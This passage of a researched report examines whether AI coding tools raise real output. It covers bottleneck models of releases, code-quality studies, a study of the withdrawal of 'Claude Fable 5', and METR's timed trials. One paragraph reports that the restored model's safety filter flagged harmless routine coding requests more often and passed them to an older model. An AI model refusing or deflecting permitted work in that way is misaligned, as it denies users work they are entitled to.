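Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do. Someone has to read each pull request, check that it fits the rest of the program, decide what goes into a release and test it. If agents double the number of pull requests while a maintainer still has ten hours a week for reviewing, many of the extra changes will wait for review. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes how this pattern looks to managers: pull requests and commits climb, but features that were in progress six weeks ago are still in progress.

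The researchers express the idea as a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with the effort that people or AI put in at this one:

output = [α × input^ρ + (1−α) × effort^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here α is a weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which works as in Kwa's formula for Anthropic's researchers. The lower σ is, the less extra input helps without extra effort.

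Now suppose AI multiplies the input by A while effort at this stage stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%, starting from the situation before AI.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A is 2.8, the factor by which commits rose with all three kinds of tool, and input and effort have equal weight (θ = 0.5), then A^−3 is about 0.046 and the bracket comes to 0.523. The gain is 1.24, so making AI's part of the work 2.8 times as productive raises output by 24%. As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero and the bracket falls to 0.5, so no improvement in AI's part could raise output by more than about 26%.

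Equal weights are an assumption. The researchers' best fit puts θ at 0.75. At that value, a single stage would turn the same 2.8-fold increase into a gain of 52%, and the gain could not exceed 59% however large the increase. But a line of code has to pass through five more stages to become part of a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. The table compares measured effects with the formula's predictions after five applications. The predictions for supervised agents rest on the assumption that these agents only write lines of code, as autocomplete does.

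| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +741% | starting point |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

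With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents did better than the prediction at every stage. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help with later work, such as editing several files together or summarising changes for a reviewer. They expect the gap between extra code and extra releases to narrow if future tools take over more of the later stages.

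The estimate of 0.25 is uncertain, though. The researchers fitted it to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of lines. They also assumed the same σ and θ at every stage. They describe the model as highly stylised and its results as suggestive.

Their own check on Docker is another reason for caution. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines and 68% more files, made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases, much the same pattern as for autocomplete. Docker does not write the developer's code, so releases can rise far less than lines changed without people holding up AI's output. Part of the gap may reflect how projects begin, since starting one can add thousands of lines in a few commits. The bottleneck explanation is plausible, and the figures for agents fit it, but the data do not show how much the bottleneck limits output.

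### Speed and code quality in open-source projects

Studies of open-source projects also raise the concern that even the increase in code may be temporary. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects whose developers had added a configuration file for the editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters.

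Projects that adopted coding agents added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines on average, with no clear change in the number of commits.

The effects on quality lasted longer. He and colleagues scanned the code with SonarQube, a program that flags likely bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code. Its warnings rose by 30%, and its complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code to scan. But complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects after the researchers accounted for size and growth.

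They estimate that complex code slows later work, which could explain some of the lost speed but not all of it, because complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects still produced more code than expected in months when someone was updating the Cursor configuration. Those months may also have been busy for other reasons, but the result suggests that the gain faded partly because people abandoned the tool.

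Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, asked whether agents add anything for projects that already use AI in the code editor. They studied 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent and 117 whose developers had already used an editor assistant. An agent had contributed at least ten pull requests to each of these projects, and each group had its own matched controls.

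| Average change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Editor assistant came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| SonarQube warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents bring a lasting gain in speed only to projects new to AI, but that code becomes harder to maintain both in these projects and in those that had already used an AI assistant in the editor. In the second group, commits rose by 16–28% in the first three months but had fallen about 35% below the expected level by month six.

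The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the table suggests. The group with editor assistants had only 73 control projects, and its standard error is compatible with anything from a 14% fall in commits to a 23% rise. These projects were also more popular and handled more pull requests, so slower merging could explain the difference even if earlier AI use had no effect. Their code was already unusually complex two months before the first agent pull request, so agents probably did not cause the whole 43%.

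Both studies count commits and lines, so they don't test whether code turns into releases. They do give a reason why it might not, which is that someone eventually has to understand the extra code before changing it. A count of this month's commits won't include that work.

### Whether the gap will last

Developers write code before they release it, so delay may explain some of the gap. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on releases builds gradually after adoption, and the estimates stop at 30 weeks. Quartz notes that the study cannot fully separate a permanent gap from a lag. However, everyone in the release analysis had published at least one release in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, so much of their gain should have appeared within 30 weeks. Delay is a better explanation for the app stores, where a good new app may take more than three months to find an audience.

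The tools are also old by current standards, since nobody in the sample adopted an agent after December 2025. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that the effect on their commits levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. The researchers think better models, more than practice, explain the growing effect.

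That is useful evidence that newer models raise coding output, although the period after Opus 4.5 was short and output was measured in commits. It does not show that the gap between the gains in commits and releases will close. Supervised agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did but commits by three times as much, so the gain in releases fell from a little over a quarter of the gain in commits to less than a fifth.

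Companies can also reorganise. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises them to make teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. The production function doesn't account for such changes because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification.

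Shifting the freed time to other work raises the ceiling a lot. Suppose that, in the example with equal weights, a developer used to spend half her time writing code and half on everything else. If AI takes over the writing completely, she can spend twice as long on the rest, which doubles her maximum output from 1.26 times its old level to 2.52 times. Kwa's formula allows for this shift, which is one reason it gives uplifts above 2 even when code and other work are poor substitutes. In practice, the time may not transfer so easily. For example, a maintainer who knows the whole program can't hand her reviews to someone who has only worked on one part of it.

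Finally, the gain at Microsoft did not fade as it did in the Cursor projects. Murphy-Hill and colleagues give two possible reasons besides the newer tools. A project's average gain can fall as less enthusiastic developers start using the tool, even if nobody's own gain has changed. Volunteers can also easily drop a frustrating tool, whereas a company may keep its staff using it.

But Microsoft's lasting 24% gain is in merged pull requests, a step between writing code and releasing software. Among users of supervised agents on GitHub, pull requests rose 65% while releases rose 20%. Microsoft's gain in finished software could likewise be much smaller than 24%.

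## The view that higher-scoring models have not yet got more work done

Developers who use coding agents must decide every month or two whether to switch to a newer model. Companies advertise each release with higher benchmark scores, and switching makes sense if a higher-scoring model also gets more real work done. Sceptics see little sign of this so far. Their best evidence comes from 19 days in June 2026 when a group of developers lost access to a stronger model and then regained it. Hua (2026) found in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that the developers merged about the same share of their pull requests with and without it.

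### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that runs tests on the agent's code. Opus 4.8, the model that most Fable users later went back to, scored 69.2%. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable the model for every customer, but that its other models would stay available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order ended on 30 June and the model returned on 1 July.

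Developers normally choose when to change models, so a study of people who switch may partly measure how keen or busy they are. Here the government set the dates, for reasons unrelated to the developers' programming.

Claude Code adds a line naming the model to each commit, and this line sometimes carries over into the pull request description. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and a control group of 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The study divides the period into four phases.

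| Phase | Dates | Fable 5 | Fable group's pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | – |
| First release | 9 to 12 June | Available | 82% |
| Suspension | 15 to 30 June | Withdrawn | 0.9% |
| Restoration | 2 to 15 July | Available | 27% |

The gaps between phases are deliberate, because a pull request opened just after a switch may contain code from the previous model.

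Hua compared the groups by difference-in-differences, the method that He and colleagues used on Cursor projects. Suppose the Fable group merged 95% of its pull requests within seven days while it had the model, and 92% during the suspension. Losing the model might explain the fall of 3 points, but so might anything else that happened in late June. If the control group went from 93% to 91% over the same dates, 2 of the 3 points would probably have gone anyway, which leaves 1 point for Fable 5 to explain. (These figures are invented.)

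The actual calculation is a regression over individual pull requests:

merged within seven days = developer + calendar day + phase (Fable group only)

The left side is 1 if the pull request went into the project within seven days and 0 if it did not. The developer and calendar-day terms do the same job as the engineer and week terms in Heilman and colleagues' model of Copilot use. The phase term measures how far the Fable group departed from the control group in each phase. The main result averages the two phases with Fable 5 and subtracts the suspension:

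effect of access = (first release + restoration) / 2 − suspension

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The estimated change in the share merged within one hour was 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8).

Hua also ran a placebo test on the two phases without Fable 5, when the groups should have moved together. Relative to the control group, the Fable group's merge rate was 2.6 points lower before the release than during the suspension (interval −6.2 to +1.1). That is compatible with no real difference, but it is larger than the main estimate. The result also depends on which baseline is used. By subtraction, the merge rate in the phases with Fable 5 was about 4 points higher than in the weeks before its release, compared with 1.4 points higher than during the suspension.

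### Five upgrades

Because the suspension was short and the estimate from it has a wide interval, Hua also studied ordinary upgrades, using 1,208 developers who moved to a new Claude model in the week after its release. Hua compared the pull requests they opened using the old model in the seven days before the release to those they opened using the new model in the seven days after.

| Upgrade in 2026 | Developers | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, points | Change in merge rate, points |
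|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, April | 115 | +10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, May | 113 | +4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, July | 404 | +10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, September | 458 | +10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, September | 118 | +18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Weighted average | 1,208 | – | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The average gives more weight to the more precise estimates. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the upgrades to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 together carry about 85% of the weight, and the upgrade to Opus 4.8 had the smallest benchmark gain.

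All five changes are negative, but they are weak evidence that newer models made things worse. Developers who did not switch also merged slightly less after most releases, and a fault in Claude Code affected both the old and the new model in the week after Opus 4.7 came out. Subtracting the change among non-switchers leaves a difference of −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9), or zero (−2.5 to +2.5) if every developer counts equally.

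Hua left three other upgrades, all with positive estimates, out of the average. Two had too few developers of the kind needed for another part of the analysis, and Hua had already looked at the data for the third. Neither reason depends on the results, and including all eight upgrades only moves the average to −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6).

Merged pull requests are closer than the merge rate to what most people mean by getting more work done. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week, relative to those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This rules out a dramatic jump in the first week with a new model, but not gains that would matter over a year. Four upgrades separated Opus 4.6 from Opus 5.5. A gain of 2.4% from each would compound to about 10%, and a gain of 10.2% from each would compound to nearly 50%.

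### From access to use

The figure of 1.4 points measures the effect of having access to Fable 5, and developers with access did not always use it. Their pull requests named it 82% of the time in the first phase and 27% in the restoration, an average of about 54 points more than during the suspension. If access affects the merge rate only through the pull requests that use Fable 5, the effect on each of those must be larger:

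1.4 / 0.54 ≈ 2.7 points

(The answer is 2.7 rather than 2.6 because Hua divided before rounding.) The interval widens in the same proportion, to between −2.6 and +8.0.

Use probably stayed low in July because Anthropic rationed the model. It initially let most subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. It later extended this arrangement to 19 July, after the study period ended, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026).

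The restored model also had a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and pass them to Opus 4.8. Some work labelled as Fable 5 may therefore have come partly from the older model. Hua does not discuss the filter, but accepts that speed and usage limits may have changed along with the model. Hua argues that someone who chooses a model by its benchmark score gets the whole product, including its limits.

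The estimate also differs between the two phases. Scaled by use, it is +0.8 points from the first release alone and +8.5 points from the restoration alone. Before scaling, the figures are about +0.6 and +2.2, so the gain was larger when developers used Fable 5 less. They may have saved a rationed model for the work where it helped most. The difference could also be chance, since the interval for the scaled restoration estimate runs from −6.3 to +23.4.

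The restoration figure is also uncertain because one developer submitted more than a quarter of the Fable group's pull requests in that phase, all with a custom footer that did not name a model. If Fable 5 wrote some of them, actual use was higher than 27% and the estimate of 2.7 is too large. Counting at most 20 pull requests per developer, to limit any one person's influence, raises the effect of access from 1.4 to 3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3). Hua concludes that the gain for a typical developer may be a few points larger than the gain for the average pull request.

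### How many pull requests could reveal a difference

In the week before an upgrade, these developers merged 95.0% of their pull requests within seven days, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only a few points. Of those who switched, 83.8% had no unmerged pull requests that week. In the Fable group, the merge rate stayed above 90% in every phase.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 reduced the share of unsolved tasks from 30.8% to 20.0%, or by about a third. Suppose it also prevented a third of the failures to merge. About 8% of the Fable group's pull requests remained unmerged during the suspension, so the merge rate would rise by a little under 3 points for work that used Fable 5. At the actual level of use, that would be about 1.5 points on average. Hua found 2.7 and 1.4. The close match is partly luck, given the wide intervals,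 but it means that the suspension is not evidence against the benchmark gain carrying over to real work. (Hua does not compare the two kinds of points directly, because they come from different tasks with different starting levels.)

The upgrades are a harder test of the same reasoning. With the five upgrades weighted as in the table, it predicts a rise of about 1.4 points, well above the upper limit of 0.2. Subtracting the change among non-switchers raises the upper limit to 0.9, which is still below the prediction.

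However, a better model can prevent a failure to merge only if bad code caused it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. If only about a third of Hua's unmerged pull requests were the agent's fault, the predicted rise falls to about half a point. That is still slightly above the limit in the main analysis, but inside the interval that allows for non-switchers.

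To address this problem, Hua looks at outcomes with more room to improve. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and this share did not rise after upgrades (0.0, −1.9 to +1.8). Among developers with at least one unmerged pull request in the week before, the merge rate of those who switched changed by −1.3 points relative to the others (−6.9 to +4.3).

Automated checks are the most informative of these outcomes because they do not depend on anyone's decision to merge. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks had at least one failure. Switching to a newer model changed that share by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0), so a large improvement would have been visible. But developers can have the agent run the tests and fix the code before opening a pull request, and this measure would miss any reduction in the fixes needed at that stage.

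### What a merge reveals about a model

In the invoicing example, a maintainer found a fault in the agent's change and asked for a correction. Most of the developers in this study had no such reviewer. About two thirds of their pull requests were in repositories they owned, and in a sample of 2,019, developers did 95% of the merging themselves. Hua concludes that a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished, and that the estimates are too small if differences between models appear mainly under someone else's review.

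The study could not test that possibility. Hua had expected other people to merge pull requests from authors with no visible role in a project, but these authors also mostly merged their own. This is probably because GitHub does not show every permission publicly.

Self-merging is common elsewhere too. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests. Submitters had themselves merged 77.5% of the accepted pull requests from agents, compared with 57.6% of those from humans. Facts about the submitter, including whether the same account merged the pull request, accounted for about three quarters of their model's power to predict which agent pull requests would be merged. The size of the change, its description and the review discussion added little.

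Review by another person is a different test from merging one's own work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes. When they rejected a change, they said whether it failed at its main purpose, broke other code or was poorly written. Developers merging their own work may not check for any of these problems.

Even when other people are involved, a merged pull request may have needed a lot of correction. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the accepted ones were merged without further changes. A newer model could make most of those changes unnecessary without changing the merge rate. Comments per pull request did not fall after the upgrades in Hua's study (+0.03, −0.06 to +0.12),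 but people working alone rarely need to comment on their own pull requests.

A merge doesn't show that the code does what its author promised, either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. They reran 30 of the merged ones and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 improved speed by less than promised, and 9 gave no significant gain or made performance worse. Among rejected fixes that reported a speed measurement, the researchers could confirm only 6 of the 23 they managed to run. Merged fixes therefore seem to be better on average, although the researchers selected and tested the two groups differently.

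They also found that a project's record of merging an agent's other pull requests predicted acceptance better than the content of the fix did. Maintainers accepted about 33% of these fixes in projects that had merged few of those pull requests, compared with 84% in projects that had merged many.

Public rankings that score models by merge rate can be skewed by these differences between projects. Hua showed this by pooling pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August, as such a ranking would. Opus 4.8's merge rate was 2.6 points higher than Fable 5's (0.5 to 4.6), even though Opus had the lower benchmark score. When Hua compared the two models only within the same developer and repository, the lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent advantage came from which developers had chosen each model and which repositories they worked in.

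### The missing pull requests

Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the study covers a small and possibly unusual part of the work. Hua found that developers merge pull requests that name the model at about the same rate as other Claude Code pull requests. The two rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in the weeks of the suspension.

The more serious problem is that labelling changed when Fable 5 was suspended. Only 84 of the 297 developers opened a pull request with a Claude line during the suspension, and only 52 opened pull requests naming a model both during the suspension and after Fable 5 returned. The rest may have stopped labelling their work or moved to another company's agent. If they moved their hardest tasks elsewhere, the remaining tasks would have been easier to merge, and losing Fable 5 would look less harmful than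 it was.

Hua therefore repeated the analysis on all of the roughly 77,000 pull requests these developers opened, whether or not they named a model. The estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). This is only a rough check, because 14% of the pull requests in the first release and 2% in the restoration named Fable 5, which dilutes any effect.

When each developer in the same data counts equally, the merge rate rises by 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1), one of the few statistically significant results in the study. Fable 5 could hardly have caused this rise through the labelled pull requests alone. They made up about 8% of the total on average, so their merge rate would have had to increase by about 45 points, but the rate was already above 90%. Either Fable 5 also wrote much of the unlabelled work, or something else caused the rise.

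The developers did not slow down without the model. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua's sampling method distorted the control group's numbers too much to allow a proper comparison. But the number of pull requests would probably have dropped if losing Fable 5 had seriously disrupted people's work. However, few of the developers can have come to depend on the model after only three days with it.

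### Why a better model might make no difference

Hua's main explanation is that developers hand over work the older model could already do. Hua cites an Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers, who said they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check or low-stakes. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. If the older model already succeeds at nearly everything people give it, they seldom give the new model the kind of harder problem that it can solve on a benchmark.

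This fits the high merge rates, and developers did not seem to give new models harder work after switching. Their descriptions stayed about as long as those of developers who did not switch, mentioned about as many files and were no more likely to describe a new feature. These are crude signs of difficulty, since a one-line request can be about a very hard bug. The survey also dates from 2025 and predates all the models in the study.

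A week is also a short time to learn what a new model can be trusted with. If Hua's explanation is right, the benefit of a better model should arrive gradually, as people find they can delegate more, and most of it would come more than seven days after each release. That would help reconcile these results with other evidence for newer models. Demirer and colleagues found that early Claude Code users made many more commits after Opus 4.5 came out, and output per person at Anthropic more than tripled over half a year in which its staff moved to stronger models. Neither study isolated the model's effect as well as Hua did, but both followed people for longer.

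Hua also suspects that the benchmarks are a poor sample of real work, because they do not test whether an agent can interpret a vague request or revise its code after review. Both explanations could be true. If developers are giving agents easy work, they could benefit from a stronger model by giving it harder tasks, but that may not help if the benchmarks measure the wrong skills.

### What the result excludes

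The study compares newer models with older ones among people who had an agent throughout, so its results do not conflict with Microsoft's 24% rise in merged pull requests, which came from first adopting command-line agents. The study is evidence against the assumption that each rise in a benchmark score brings an immediate and similar rise in merged work. Hua calculates that the main estimates are compatible with merge-rate gains of at most about 4 percentage points from access to Fable 5 and 0.2 points from an average upgrade. Access to Fable 5 could still have a substantial benefit, since a 4-point rise would halve the number of unmerged pull requests.

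The title's claim that these models "did not get more work done" goes further than the data, because Hua did not measure the time people spent. The median pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened, so most of the work, including any struggle with the agent, came before that. If a stronger model had fixed the invoicing bug correctly at the first attempt, the maintainer would not have had to write a comment and review the fix again, but Hua's data would still show one merged pull request.

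Hua agrees that measuring time saved would take a randomised trial, but points out that trials have their own problems. Participants know they are being studied, often work on tasks they did not choose, and may ignore the tool they receive. In one large experiment, only 44% of the developers at a company who were given an AI coding tool had adopted it after 29 weeks. Trials that time people on their real work have been small, and the best-known had 16 developers.

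## How long the same work takes with and without AI

Nobody can observe how long work done with AI would have taken by hand, but randomised trials can estimate it by allowing AI for a random selection of developers or tasks. With enough developers or tasks, the average time taken without AI is roughly that time.

Early trials tested autocomplete tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of its developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26.08% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3%, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. However, the researchers measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, and that count can also rise when developers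 split the same work into smaller pieces.

### METR's trial in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR timed tasks instead of counting them. They recruited 16 open-source developers who, on average, had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

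Each developer listed real issues from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They submitted each change for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked on it, including any revisions after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

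Because the developers had defined the issues before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing wordier code or more pull requests. The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer per issue when they could use AI (95% interval +2% to +39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted for difficulty because the AI-allowed issues happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

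Almost everyone had expected AI to save time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before each issue | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers could predict fairly well which issues would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for issues done with AI and 0.59 for those done without. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and using it for months barely changed their minds. People learn little about this from experience because they never see the same issue done both ways.

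In an August post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it had considered describing only the gap between AI's expected and actual effects, without stressing that AI slowed people down. The gap is better supported than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but even if AI slowed developers by only 2%, they would have overestimated its help by 22 percentage points.

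### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by what the developers were doing. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time instead on prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

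The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the AI was often wrong. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt he threw away. More than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept.

The size of the projects probably made such errors more common, and AI could help less because the developers were already skilled. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks they had more experience with. They also relied on unwritten knowledge. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the AI had no information about.

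The fifth cause was developers' over-optimism about AI. Nobody had to use AI on the issues where it was allowed, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

These causes suggest that AI would have done better in unfamiliar code, and some of the developers' notes support this. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit), thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better tools might save even these developers time.

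Participants who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings weigh against critics' suggestion that the participants did not know how to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The study does not show whether several hundred hours would have helped.

Developers may also have done more on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour, which could mean extra features or tests, or just longer code. But if extra work explained the slowdown, developers who said AI led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less. Some developers also said they used AI more than was useful because they were in a study, and the data do not show clearly how much that mattered.

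Effort could explain part of the gap between the working times developers reported in the trial and their belief that AI had made them faster. Some participants found work with AI easier, and an hour of easier work may feel shorter. A reader quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that the developers were thinking of their own effort, while the trial measured elapsed time. That is not quite right, because the developers reported time spent working, not elapsed time.

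The newsletter also includes the objection that participants did not use background agents, which work on one task while the developer does another. This limitation was minor in early 2025 but matters much more for today's tools.

### How the result compares with other studies

Most earlier experiments had found that AI saved time. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages with and without AI divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If a task takes an hour without AI, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a *g* of 0.33 is a saving of about 10 minutes.

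The combined estimate was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58), but it varied greatly by setting.

| Setting | Studies | Estimated *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 |

Only the laboratory estimate differs clearly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but a model's training data probably includes a lot of similar code. METR's result therefore looks less unusual compared with other studies of open-source work than with laboratory experiments.

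Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication, and the combined estimate settled at about 0.33 without rising. They suggest that more capable models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This evidence is weak, because adding one study to a dozen others changes a running average very little. The type of study may also have changed over the same period. The search stopped at 2025, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about current agents.

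Nine of the studies timed tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines of code, so the 0.33 should not be read as a typical saving. Wittig and colleagues conclude from their review that the evidence does not yet support simple claims that hold in every context.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As in the first trial, METR randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

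| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2 to +39) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38 to +9) |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15 to +9) |

AI slowed returning developers down in the first trial but appeared to save them time in the second, which suggests that the tools had improved. But both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the central estimates unreliable. It thinks they probably understate how much time AI saved, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

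More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. If AI helps the people who refuse the most, the trial will mostly include people it helps less, and its estimate of the time saved will be too low. That assumes developers can judge roughly how much AI helps them, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. A developer may also refuse because working by hand has become tedious, whether or not it is slower.

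Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, while the other two each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. On all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%.

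A reanalysis of the trial found about twice the average time saving on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, which is some evidence that their expectations were at least in the right direction.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers then gave up less money if they stayed out of the trial or withheld a task, so this probably increased both biases in the same direction. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

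Some developers then left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to give up on the longest tasks, the ones they completed without AI would be unusually quick, which would again make AI look less useful than it is. Giving up on tasks regardless of length would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

Using several agents at once also made it harder to report time accurately. A developer who works on a second task while an agent handles the first has to decide how much time to report for each. The trial will understate the time saved if she reports the whole period for the first task, but may overstate it if she reports only the minutes she spent typing instructions and leaves out checking the result and getting back into the task. METR does not say which error was more common. The trial also times issues one by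 one, so it can miss the benefit of running agents in parallel, which makes an understatement more likely overall.

Participants also told METR that their work sometimes differed in code quality, or in how much testing and documentation it included. This could bias the estimate in either direction, because the trial does not count the benefit when a change takes the same time but includes better tests, or the extra work when someone has to repair a quick change later.

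METR thinks selection problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Agents therefore probably saved experienced open-source developers some time by late 2025. The trial is poor evidence of how much time they saved, especially for the most enthusiastic users, who were the most likely not to take part.

### Estimating how long work would have taken by hand

If developers will not work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long their finished work would have taken. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated

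time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

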